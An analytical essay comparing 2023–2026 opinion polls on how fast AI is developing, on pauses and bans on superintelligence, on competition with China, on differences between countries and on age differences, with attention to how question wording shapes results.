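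In September 2026, AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. In the same month, 68% of likely voters told Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, that they supported a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. One would expect fewer people to support a pause and a ban than to think AI is developing too fast. The two polls covered different populations, and a few people may be content with today's pace and still want superintelligence banned, but much of the explanation is how the pollsters asked the questions.

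### Too fast

In the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast, 30% were happy with the pace, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were uncertain. In a Fox News poll published in early 2026, about six in ten registered voters thought AI was moving too quickly, three in ten thought the pace was right and 6% thought it too slow. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on a probability panel from 24 to 28 September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In that survey, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

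Most of the apparent 15-point rise over three years could come from the different answer options. AP-NORC's three shares add up to 99%, so almost everyone picked one, while nearly a fifth of the AIMS respondents were uncertain. Among those who gave a view in 2023, 60% chose "too fast" (49 out of 81.5), only four points below the 2026 figure. This assumes that the uncertain respondents would have split like everyone else, which nobody can check.

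The Fox News question was also about the *use* of AI in the United States, not its development. A voter annoyed by customer service chatbots could answer "too fast" without having an opinion about what AI laboratories should build next. So a majority of people with an opinion have probably thought since 2023 that AI is moving too fast, but it is unclear whether that majority has grown.

### Slowing down or stopping

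Most people also favour a slowdown when a pollster proposes one. In 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, and Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. A more detailed version of the question again found 72% for slowing down, but 15% for speeding up, with fewer people undecided.

Questions with only two answers give similar figures, though the answers are rarely equally attractive. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% favoured rapid advances. The faster option meant rushing and risking mistakes, which is hard to endorse even for someone impatient for better AI.

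In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which of four options came closest to people's view of what AI companies in the United States should do. The largest group, 47%, chose slowing down, and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". Only 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up, as the Egyptian news site El Balad reported. These results can be accurately summarized as three-quarters of Americans wanting AI slowed or stopped, or as two-thirds choosing an option other than stopping.

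In Quinnipiac's poll, 14% wanted to keep the current pace of AI development, which is hard to reconcile with the 27% who told AP-NORC the same month that the pace was about right. One reason may be that "about right" is a middle answer between too fast and too slow, and Quinnipiac offered no such option. According to El Balad, Quinnipiac also described both stopping and slowing down as giving time to evaluate safety, and giving people a reason to choose an option usually increases support for it.

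In a CBS News survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most people wanted AI development to slow, but very few wanted it to stop completely. The difference from Quinnipiac's 30% is probably real, because the polls proposed different kinds of stop. A complete stop has no stated end, while a stop for safety evaluation could be over in months. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, concluded from its polling in 2024 that people did not see stopping AI as an option. CBS's result still fits that conclusion, but Quinnipiac's suggests that a sizeable minority will consider a stop if they are promised that it will end.

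### Pauses, bans and "until proven safe"

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the most detailed American survey on prohibition. The institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns on the issue and organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel from 29 September to 5 October 2025.

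Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the texts that respondents read first. One described "expert-level AI", which works on its own and matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Another described "superhuman AI", which greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and added that, according to many researchers, AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in only months or even weeks. Both texts noted that supporters expect large benefits and critics warn of serious risks. Respondents also rated lists of those benefits and risks. They had therefore heard more about the subject than most Americans, some of it alarming.

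For superhuman AI, 30% thought that nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% thought that nobody should until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute publicised the combined figure of 64%. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. For expert-level AI, 17% chose "never" and 40% wanted to wait for proof. Counting the people who wanted to wait for proof as opponents roughly doubles the opposition to superhuman AI and more than triples the opposition to expert-level AI.

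| Survey | Proposal | Form of the question | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | A six-month pause on AI development | One proposal, judged alone | 69% |
| AIMS, 2023 | A ban on general AI smarter than humans | One proposal, judged alone | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | One proposal, judged alone | 64% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | One of several options | 30% |
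| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Never develop it, or not until proven safe | Two options added together | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show it can be controlled | Agree or disagree | 82% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | One of four options | 30% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI until rules exist, and ban superintelligence | One proposal, judged alone | 68% |

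Support in the table depends heavily on what else people could choose. At least 63% supported each proposal that people judged alone, while 30% chose each drastic option offered alongside a milder one. In the AIMS survey, 63% backed an unconditional ban on general AI smarter than humans, almost exactly the combined share who chose "never" or "not until proven safe" in the Future of Life Institute's survey. If the two samples were comparable, roughly half of those who support a ban would choose "not until proven safe" when a pollster offered it.

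Many people also seem to accept a pause without preferring it. If everyone who chose the stop option in Quinnipiac's poll supported the institute's immediate pause, and nobody who wanted to keep the pace or speed up did, about seven in ten of those who chose "slow down" would also have to support the pause for the total to reach 64%. This is only a rough estimate because the polls were a year apart.

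People can also agree to a condition like "until proven safe" while disagreeing about when it would be met. Someone who expects proof to take six months and wants a short delay can choose the same answer as someone who expects it never to come and effectively wants a ban. The condition is also awkward to reject, because a person who does so seems to be asking for AI that nobody has shown to be safe.

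Some answers in these surveys were careless. Bryson Gillette asked whether each risk was a good or a bad reason *not* to develop superhuman AI. 66% called potential human extinction a good reason and 23% a bad one. A few of the 23% may have meant that extinction is too unlikely to count, but 22% to 24% called each risk on the list a bad reason, which looks more like confusion over the double negative. Among those who scored lowest on a quiz about AI's abilities, 39% supported unrestricted development, although an immediate pause was one of that group's two most popular approaches. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported regulation that slows AI, but 37% opposed it when the question was worded as opposition. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least eight points must come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks.

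The Data for Progress poll asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the plan and 25% opposed it, with majority support among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%). Because one question covered both measures, voters could not support the pause without also supporting the ban, so support for the ban alone could be lower than 68%.

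The bill's definition probably also raised support, because it describes superintelligent programs as able to surpass human thinking and to resist attempts to shut them down. Few people would want any machine to resist shutdown, and 86% of the likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Bryson Gillette's poll defined superhuman AI only by its abilities, and its respondents had just read about what it might achieve. News is a less likely explanation for the high support, because Data for Progress published its results the day after the Anthropic researcher's resignation and must have done most of its interviews earlier.

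### Staying ahead of China

President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China the advantage, Fortune reported. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 69% of adults thought it important that the United States keep competing with China in developing AI, according to El Balad. But 81% thought safety should take priority over staying ahead, so at least half held both views. At least 46% thought competing was important and also wanted companies to slow down or stop.

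The CBS poll contains a sharper conflict, since most respondents wanted AI development to slow and most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The country could do both if it had a long lead or if China slowed down too. Few Americans seem to think it has such a lead. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that those who thought China was more advanced in AI outnumbered those who named the United States by three to one, although many were unsure. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reported that only 15% were confident their country would have the most advanced AI in a decade. More likely, people endorse two attractive goals when a pollster raises them one at a time, without working out whether both are possible.

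Beating China also seems less important to the public when a survey offers a finer scale. In Pew's June survey, 43% thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, and 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. The remaining 35% must have called it somewhat important or given no answer. Adding them to the 43% gives 78%, close to the 79% in Gallup's 2025 survey who called it important to have more advanced AI than other countries. One pollster can therefore report that four in five Americans want to lead and another that two in five do, even if opinion is the same in both samples. In AP-NORC's survey, slightly under half rated competition with China as extremely or very important for government policy, similar to Pew's result, while about eight in ten gave that rating to keeping AI under human control.

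Several pollsters have made people choose between caution and the race:

| Poll | Cautious option | Alternative | Chose caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries | Moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, to manage risks to the country | Rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% |
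| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead goes to China | Keeping the lead | A majority |

TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported the first of these results, from a sample of 1,040. Its cautious option promised protection from foreign adversaries, so voters who worried mainly about China could choose it too. In the second poll, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 1,001 registered voters weighed risks to the United States against its position in the AI race. That question was more balanced, although "careful" still sounds better than "rapid", and the cautious option didn't mention falling behind.

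Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* included falling behind China in the wording of the cautious option, and a majority of 2,702 registered voters still chose it. This is the best evidence that people prefer caution even when it could mean losing ground to China. Pew's finding points to a weakness in this evidence, because respondents who believe China is already ahead would not think they were giving up an American lead.

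In the Bryson Gillette survey, 59% of respondents thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 67% said the same of solving major scientific problems. Most respondents would still require developers to wait for proof of safety or never build it. They seem to treat competition as one consideration among several, while politicians who oppose a slowdown treat it as decisive.

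### Agreements with other countries

Americans who want both caution and a lead over China would face less of a conflict if China slowed down too. In the 2024 poll that TIME reported, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The first option assumed that America was ahead and could make others comply. That is closer to policing than to a treaty, so support for it is little evidence of whether voters would accept limits that China helped write.

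The AIMS survey asked about something closer to a worldwide agreement in 2023, when 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. A ban on such AI itself had 63% support. Making the ban global seems to have changed support little, although the two proposals also differ in what they would ban.

Americans also support giving international experts a say. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations ranked first, national regulators a very close second and the companies building it fourth. But endorsing a scientific body is easier than accepting a treaty that binds one's own government, and Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had no clear preference for international rules over national ones.

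None of these questions about agreements specified whether China would take part, or what would happen if it joined and then cheated. The Change Research result suggests that many voters would keep strict rules without Chinese cooperation, but rules slow companies much less than a pause does. A pollster could measure how China's participation affects support by asking a random half of a sample about a pause that China had agreed to join and the other half about a pause that it had refused to join.

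## How do attitudes differ between countries?

An international agreement to slow AI would need public support outside the United States. From 13 to 15 September 2026, during the month of public warnings about AI, the British research company Public First put the same questions about AI to more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. The news organisation Politico commissioned the poll. The margin of error in each country was 2.2 points, according to the Ukrainian-language news site Irtafax.

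### Six Western countries

Public First asked people whether AI development should pause, because AI is already advanced enough and a pause would reduce the risks, or continue, because it would bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 30.6% to 39.8%. At least 9% of people in every country chose neither.

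A pause was the most popular answer in all six countries but did not clearly win a majority in any. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's report, correctly calls this a plurality. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account, says a majority of adults want a pause, although the figures it quotes run from 45% to 51%.

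The countries differed little. Germany and Britain were almost six points apart, and that gap is probably real because its margin of error is about 3.1 points. But a question's wording can change a result by much more. At least 45% of Americans chose a pause in Public First's poll, while only 30% chose to stop development in a Quinnipiac University Poll that month, which also offered slowing down. Public First didn't offer slower development as an option, and many people who wanted it presumably chose the pause.

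Between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country said there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, with the United States, France, Britain and Canada all close to two-thirds. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or nonexistent. People who saw at least a moderate risk differed widely on how large it was. On average, 12% of all respondents said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and 26% called the risk moderate. If those averages are right, between 29% and 39% must have chosen one of the two strongest answers, "almost certain" or "substantial".

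A minority of Americans also gave very high probabilities in a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, which makes it more plausible that one adult in eight expects near-certain destruction. Some of these respondents may have been expressing alarm rather than estimating a probability.

Public First also asked whether people would accept their country falling behind in AI if that made development safer. In Britain and Canada, 53% would, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), a Hungarian report on the poll. Change Research found a similar result among American voters, but Britons and Canadians had less to give up, since the leading AI companies are mostly American and Chinese.

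### Britain and continental Europe

Before the September warnings, YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* had reported that 25% to 28% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, while 31% to 36% expected the opposite. In the Western European countries it surveyed, 14% to 27% expected the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits. The two groups differed less on jobs. The most common answer in every country was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and Britons and Australians were the most likely to say so, at 66%.

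The difference between English-speaking and other countries is less clear on other questions. Pew Research Center's 2026 survey found high concern in Australia, Canada and the United States, but also in Greece, Italy and Poland. In the Politico poll, the French were about as likely as Britons and Americans to see AI as at least a moderate risk to humanity. YouGov asked people to compare AI's benefits with its drawbacks, and someone can expect AI to be useful and still think it dangerous.

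Germany had the lowest support for a pause, possibly because Germans are less concerned about AI than is typical in high-income countries. More than half of Germans have heard or read a lot about AI, and Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that only 26% of that group were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of Germans who had heard less. These figures put the share of all Germans who were more concerned than excited at about a third, below the median of 40% for high-income countries. Hearing about AI may have reassured Germans, but those who were already interested in technology may also have followed the news more closely.

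Continental Europeans want AI regulated, but the Politico poll did not ask about rules, so it shows only part of what they want. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nine countries in which people used AI, saw benefits in it and wanted it regulated rather than banned. The article also makes a political argument, warning the European left against leading a culture war over AI. The two polls can both be accurate, because someone who would choose safety rules if offered them may choose a pause when the only alternative is to carry on.

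In the European Union's 2026 Digital Decade survey, 85% of respondents wanted digital infrastructure under European control and 82% wanted to reduce dependence on technology from outside the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. Both goals would be harder to reach if Europe paused AI development while others continued, but the survey did not ask people to choose between these goals and a pause.

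Opinion of AI became more negative in parts of Europe and in Australia between 2025 and 2026. Pew found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose by nine points in Sweden, eight in Poland, seven in the Netherlands, six in Hungary and four in Australia. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of warnings about AI, reports a similar trend in Britain.

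These rises seem to contradict Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which shows that the share of people who thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 in many of the 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed. However, the Ipsos and Pew series cover different years. Gallup's American series also became more favourable up to 2025 and then reversed, so a similar turn may have happened elsewhere. Ipsos and Pew also ask different questions, so comparing them cannot establish whether or when opinion turned.

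### Two surveys of 37 countries

People outside the West also worry about AI. An earlier Public First survey, reported by GZERO Media (2026), covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Two large surveys have different results on whether people outside the West are more hopeful about AI on balance.

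In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published survey results within a week of each other, each covering 37 countries. Pew found that in 34 of its 37 countries, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. Gallup found that in 34 of its 37 countries, positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presented Gallup's results as showing that optimism outweighed concern. Microsoft, which sells AI products, was Gallup's partner in the survey.

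Gallup and Pew surveyed sets of countries that only partly overlap. Gallup's included China and Vietnam, which Pew's did not, while Pew's included Germany and France. The difference in their questions matters more. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, explain that Gallup first tried asking whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried. In test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, many refused to choose. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore asked a separate yes/no question about each feeling.

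In a Gallup poll, an average of 72% of people said they felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% said they felt worried, sad or angry, so at least 13% reported both kinds of feeling (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*). The positive total includes curiosity, which doesn't imply approval, since people can be curious about something that frightens them. Pew asked people to weigh their concern against their excitement, and a median of 37% were more concerned and 41% were equally concerned and excited. Israel was the only country where more people were primarily excited than primarily concerned.

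Pew apparently counts one group as larger than another only when the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In South Korea, 61% of people were equally concerned and excited about AI, 21% were mainly excited, and at most 18% were mainly concerned. The small lead of excitement over concern could be due to chance.

The Gallup and Pew surveys asked different questions, and a country can look optimistic on one but not the other. In Singapore, which took part in both, 83% of people who had heard of AI told Gallup that it would mostly improve their daily lives, according to *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. But Pew did not find more excitement than concern there.

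Gallup also put its attitude questions only to people who had heard of AI, and their share varied enormously between countries. In Malawi, 12% had heard of AI and 3% had ever used it. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, so its figures on Malawian attitudes rest on roughly 120 people and have a margin of error of at least nine points. A majority of that group could be as little as 7% of Malawian adults. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that, among those who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries expected it to improve their daily lives and majorities in 18 expected it to be good for their country.

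In three countries, the United States, Egypt and Palestine, people had more negative feelings about AI than positive ones. American opinion is hard to state precisely because press reports differ on what one figure means. Cave says that 36% of Americans saw AI as mostly helpful, while ABC Color says that 36% expected it to harm people in their country. Ipsos, which surveyed 32 countries for its 2026 AI Monitor, provides clearer evidence. Its *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans thought AI's current effect on society was negative, 10% thought it was positive and a majority thought it was mixed.

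China and Vietnam were at the positive end of Gallup's ranking. In China, 93% of those who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and 93% expected it to help people in their country. In Vietnam, both figures were 91%. According to the review by Dreksler and colleagues, earlier surveys had also found people in China and India more positive than people in the United States and Britain.

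### Are people in poorer countries really more optimistic?

Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) allows a more careful comparison because its survey covers 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries and includes people who know little about AI. The report gives the medians for each group.

| View | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
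|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the next 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure about AI's effect on jobs | 22% | 34% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| More concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Have heard nothing about AI | 9% | 28% |

People in middle-income countries are less concerned about AI than people in high-income countries, but no more excited. In both groups, the concerned outnumber the excited by more than two to one. Much of the apparent optimism in poorer countries therefore reflects a smaller share of people who are mainly concerned and a larger share who are both concerned and excited or have no answer.

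The difference on jobs is more solid, because leaving out people who were not sure narrows it only from 19 points to about 16. Among the rest, about 71% in high-income countries and 55% in middle-income countries expected fewer jobs. These figures are rough because they are calculated from medians and may not match any actual country.

Many people in India are undecided about AI's effect on jobs, but some are optimistic. Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries* reports Pew's figures for India: 29% expected fewer jobs, 21% more jobs and 12% little difference, while 35% were unsure. Among Indians who gave a view, about a third expected AI to add jobs. The median share expecting more jobs across all the countries surveyed was 9%.

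Several poor countries (Afghanistan, Malawi, Bangladesh and Egypt) were among the least optimistic in Gallup's survey, while Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, was among the most optimistic. A country's income clearly influences how people expect AI to affect jobs, but Pew found it much less closely related to how concerned or excited they are about AI in daily life.

### Testing the explanations

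The simplest explanation for the gap is that people in poorer countries worry less about AI because they know less about it. Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?* makes this argument from Pew's data. India ranks 34th of 37 countries in the share of people who have heard a lot about AI, and in the United States awareness and concern have both risen since 2022.

Differences in awareness of AI can help explain why expectations of job losses vary between countries, since in about half of Pew's countries people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses. Awareness doesn't explain why general concern is nine points higher in high-income countries, because in many countries people who had heard a lot were more optimistic. In Germany, concern was 15 points lower among them. The share who have heard a lot is 23 points higher in high-income countries, so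 if the German difference held everywhere, concern should be about three and a half points lower in high-income countries than elsewhere (0.23 × 15). Something other than awareness must account for the gap, unless awareness has very different effects in different countries.

Countries' experience with AI doesn't match their attitudes well either. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that promotes new technology, argued that people had come to fear AI before they had much experience with it, because a third of Politico's respondents had never or only very rarely used it, Magyar Nemzet reported. But Americans were among the most worried, though only 32% of them told Gallup that they had never tried AI, compared with a median of 57% across the 37 countries. Singapore, China and Israel are optimistic and have a larger share of daily users than the United States (23%), but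 Vietnam is also optimistic, and only 12% of people there use AI daily.

Economic hopes are a more promising explanation. Cave quotes Husan Chahal of the National Bureau of Asian Research, who says many Asian governments present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam, says Vietnamese workers are still cheap enough to compete with AI agents. That would explain why people there don't fear for their jobs, but it would not explain attitudes in Singapore, where wages are high. The published comparisons use national income rather than its growth rate, so they do not show whether people in fast-growing economies are more hopeful.

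Widespread fear of job losses evidently doesn't make people in every country dislike AI in general. About seven in ten South Koreans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and at least around four in ten expect it to widen the gap between rich and poor. These shares are among the highest in Pew's survey, yet South Koreans are among the least likely to be mainly concerned about AI.

Trust in government is another possible cause, since people may worry less about a technology if they expect the state to control it. A comparison of Bangladesh and Colombia is evidence against this. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports that about eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with roughly four in ten or fewer in Colombia. In Gallup's survey, however, Bangladesh was among the least optimistic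 countries, while optimists outnumbered pessimists in Colombia. Two countries are too few to settle the question.

The trust figures may also have little to do with AI. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) found that only 4% of Bangladeshis had heard or read a lot about it, so most of those who trusted their country to regulate AI were probably expressing general confidence in their government. In China, people may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that the government promotes, which could inflate the 93% that Gallup recorded. But Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment showed no clear preference for safety over innovation, which suggests that the optimism there is at least partly real.

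Online surveys probably exaggerate optimism in poorer countries. Ipsos (2026), for example, surveyed about 21,000 adults online for Google in autumn 2025, in 21 countries including India and Brazil. In Pew's survey, 39% of Indians had heard or read nothing about AI, and few of them are likely to be on an online panel. People with more education and higher incomes are more aware of AI and less concerned about it, so a panel made up mostly of them will make a country look more hopeful. It will probably also overstate worry about jobs, because in many middle-income countries these people are more likely to expect job losses.

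Gallup's method has a similar effect because it skips people who have never heard of AI, but that cannot explain all of the optimism in China. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that a median of 81% of adults across Gallup's countries had heard of AI. Even if only 81% of Chinese adults had heard of it, 93% of them would still be three-quarters of all Chinese adults.

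People in some countries may also be more inclined to say yes to survey questions, which would inflate the positive feelings in Gallup's yes/no questions. But this tendency should inflate worry, sadness and anger too, and the seven wealthy Western countries in the survey dominated Gallup's ranking of the most concerned. It also can't explain the answers on daily life, because people had to choose between better and worse.

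Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that across 32 countries 49% agreed that AI's potential benefits outweighed its environmental costs, while 39% disagreed. People in English-speaking countries and Western Europe were more likely to disagree. Ipsos often asks people whether they agree with a statement, so some of that gap may exist because people in some countries are more willing to contradict one.

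Asia looks less optimistic in YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, which used a different format. It reports that 22% of people felt cautious about AI's growing role, 17% concerned, 16% optimistic and 7% excited. People probably picked a single word, since those shares add up to 62%. Indonesians were the most likely to choose "cautious", at 34%, just ahead of Poles at 33%. Hong Kong had the largest optimistic share, also 33%. These differences are too large to describe Asia as a whole as optimistic.

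National mood may also matter. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, suggested to Gault that people who are already stressed may let that stress affect their answers about AI. This could help explain why Egypt and Palestine were, along with the United States, the only places where negative feelings prevailed. He added that Gallup's data could not separate feelings about AI from people's wider circumstances. A survey could test this by asking the same people about another new technology and checking whether the gap between countries stays the same.

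### Trust in the countries that would lead

Attitudes to AI also affect whom people abroad would trust to regulate it, which would matter for any agreement that included China. In 2026 Pew asked people in 12 countries, most of them middle-income, whether they trusted China, the United States and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. A median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. In half the countries, people trusted their own government more than any of the three.

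Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) had found the reverse a year earlier, with people in 25 countries tending to trust the EU most and China least. The change is not evidence that China gained ground, because Pew surveyed a different set of countries in 2026, and people in middle-income countries generally have a better opinion of China. The choice of countries also matters in Public First's 15-country survey, which included eight advanced economies, such as Japan, Germany and the United States itself. Constantin's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (2026) reports that most respondents in that survey thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability but trusted it less.

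People's trust in another country to regulate AI depends heavily on what they think of that country. Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, told reporters that improving views of China in middle-income countries probably contributed to the high level of trust in it to regulate AI, according to IOL's *IA vai roubar empregos?*, a Portuguese report. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view.

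## Which groups worry most?

Groups of Americans can differ more over AI than countries do. In Public First's September 2026 poll, six Western countries differed by less than six points on pausing AI. In AP-NORC's poll later that month, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, as Pointer reported for The Epoch Times.

Pew found 52% of US adults more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026. Over those three years, the share rose 13 points among adults under 30 and 10 points among Democrats, but fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and 10 points among Republicans.

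Most polls can detect only large differences between groups. When AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,165 adults in July, its margin of error was 3.7 points for the whole sample, 5.4 for the 530 Democrats and 6.0 for the 379 Republicans. The margin on the gap between the parties was therefore about eight points, so chance alone could produce a seven-point gap. Age groups are smaller still. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey of 1,320 people included 213 under 30 and 289 aged 65 and over. Allowing for the survey's weighting, a gap between those two groups has to exceed about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance.

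### Young adults catch up

Pew Research Center gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited:

| Pew survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern jumped in every age group between 2022 and 2023. After 2024 it rose another 16 points among under-30s, barely moved among people over 65 and fell among those aged 50 to 64. Pew describes under-30s as now about as concerned as the oldest group, since the four-point gap is too small to mean much. The share of under-30s who were mainly excited fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

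On some questions, young adults are now more negative about AI than older adults. The share of under-30s telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, compared with 39% of all adults. The share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of under-30s and 30% of people over 65 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. In AP-NORC's September poll, 70% of under-30s and 60% of people aged 60 or older said AI was developing "too fast", a difference that is probably only just statistically significant.

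In other polls, older people were more worried. YouGov (2026) found in May that 64% of under-30s and 79% of people over 65 thought AI was moving too fast, and that under-30s were the most optimistic age group about its long-term effects. The same month, CBS News (2026), whose polls YouGov conducts, reported that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to foresee job cuts. In March, however, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 81% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 on) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57% of people born before 1946.

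Differences in how pollsters recruit young respondents probably explain part of this. YouGov relies on volunteers, and opt-in samples are least accurate for young adults. Pew, Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and Annenberg all recruit at random, so their results deserve more weight here. But recruitment can't explain all of it, because two Fox News polls taken weeks apart both used random samples and found different age patterns. In the earlier poll, under-30s were likelier than over-65s to favour careful development over a race with China. In the later one, over-65s were likelier than under-30s to say the use of AI was moving too fast. Older voters may dislike the AI they already encounter and still want to beat China.

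### Why young adults became more negative

In an NBC News poll of registered voters in March, those aged 18 to 34 gave AI a net rating (positive views minus negative ones) of minus 44, and Republican pollster Micah Roberts told NBC that fears about jobs were especially relevant to them and to women under 50, according to Newsmax. Young people looking for entry-level work have reason to worry about software that does routine tasks. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of 18- to 34-year-olds believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, though Axios thinks the real share is lower.

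But people in their 30s and 40s worry more than younger adults about the jobs they have. In Annenberg's spring survey, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 and 29% of under-30s were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Quinnipiac found a similar pattern among employed people, with 34% of millennials and 26% of Generation Z concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. These answers could be consistent with the 81% expecting fewer opportunities. For example, a 23-year-old who works in a café while applying for office jobs might think her current job is safe but her prospects are poor. No pollster cited here asked about the job people hope to get next.

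Heavier use is a weaker explanation for young people's negative views. Under-30s do use AI more than people over 65, but Annenberg found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a bad effect on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. If using AI improved people's opinion of it, the young should be more favourable. People may also use AI more because they already like it.

Young adults' worries about learning and creativity come partly from seeing AI in use around them. In April, 58% of 18- to 34-year-olds told Quinnipiac University (2026) that college students were more likely to use AI to avoid learning than to help themselves learn, compared with 47% of all adults. Pew has found that most people under 30 use chatbots and that they are as likely to say these tools hurt their own creativity as help it.

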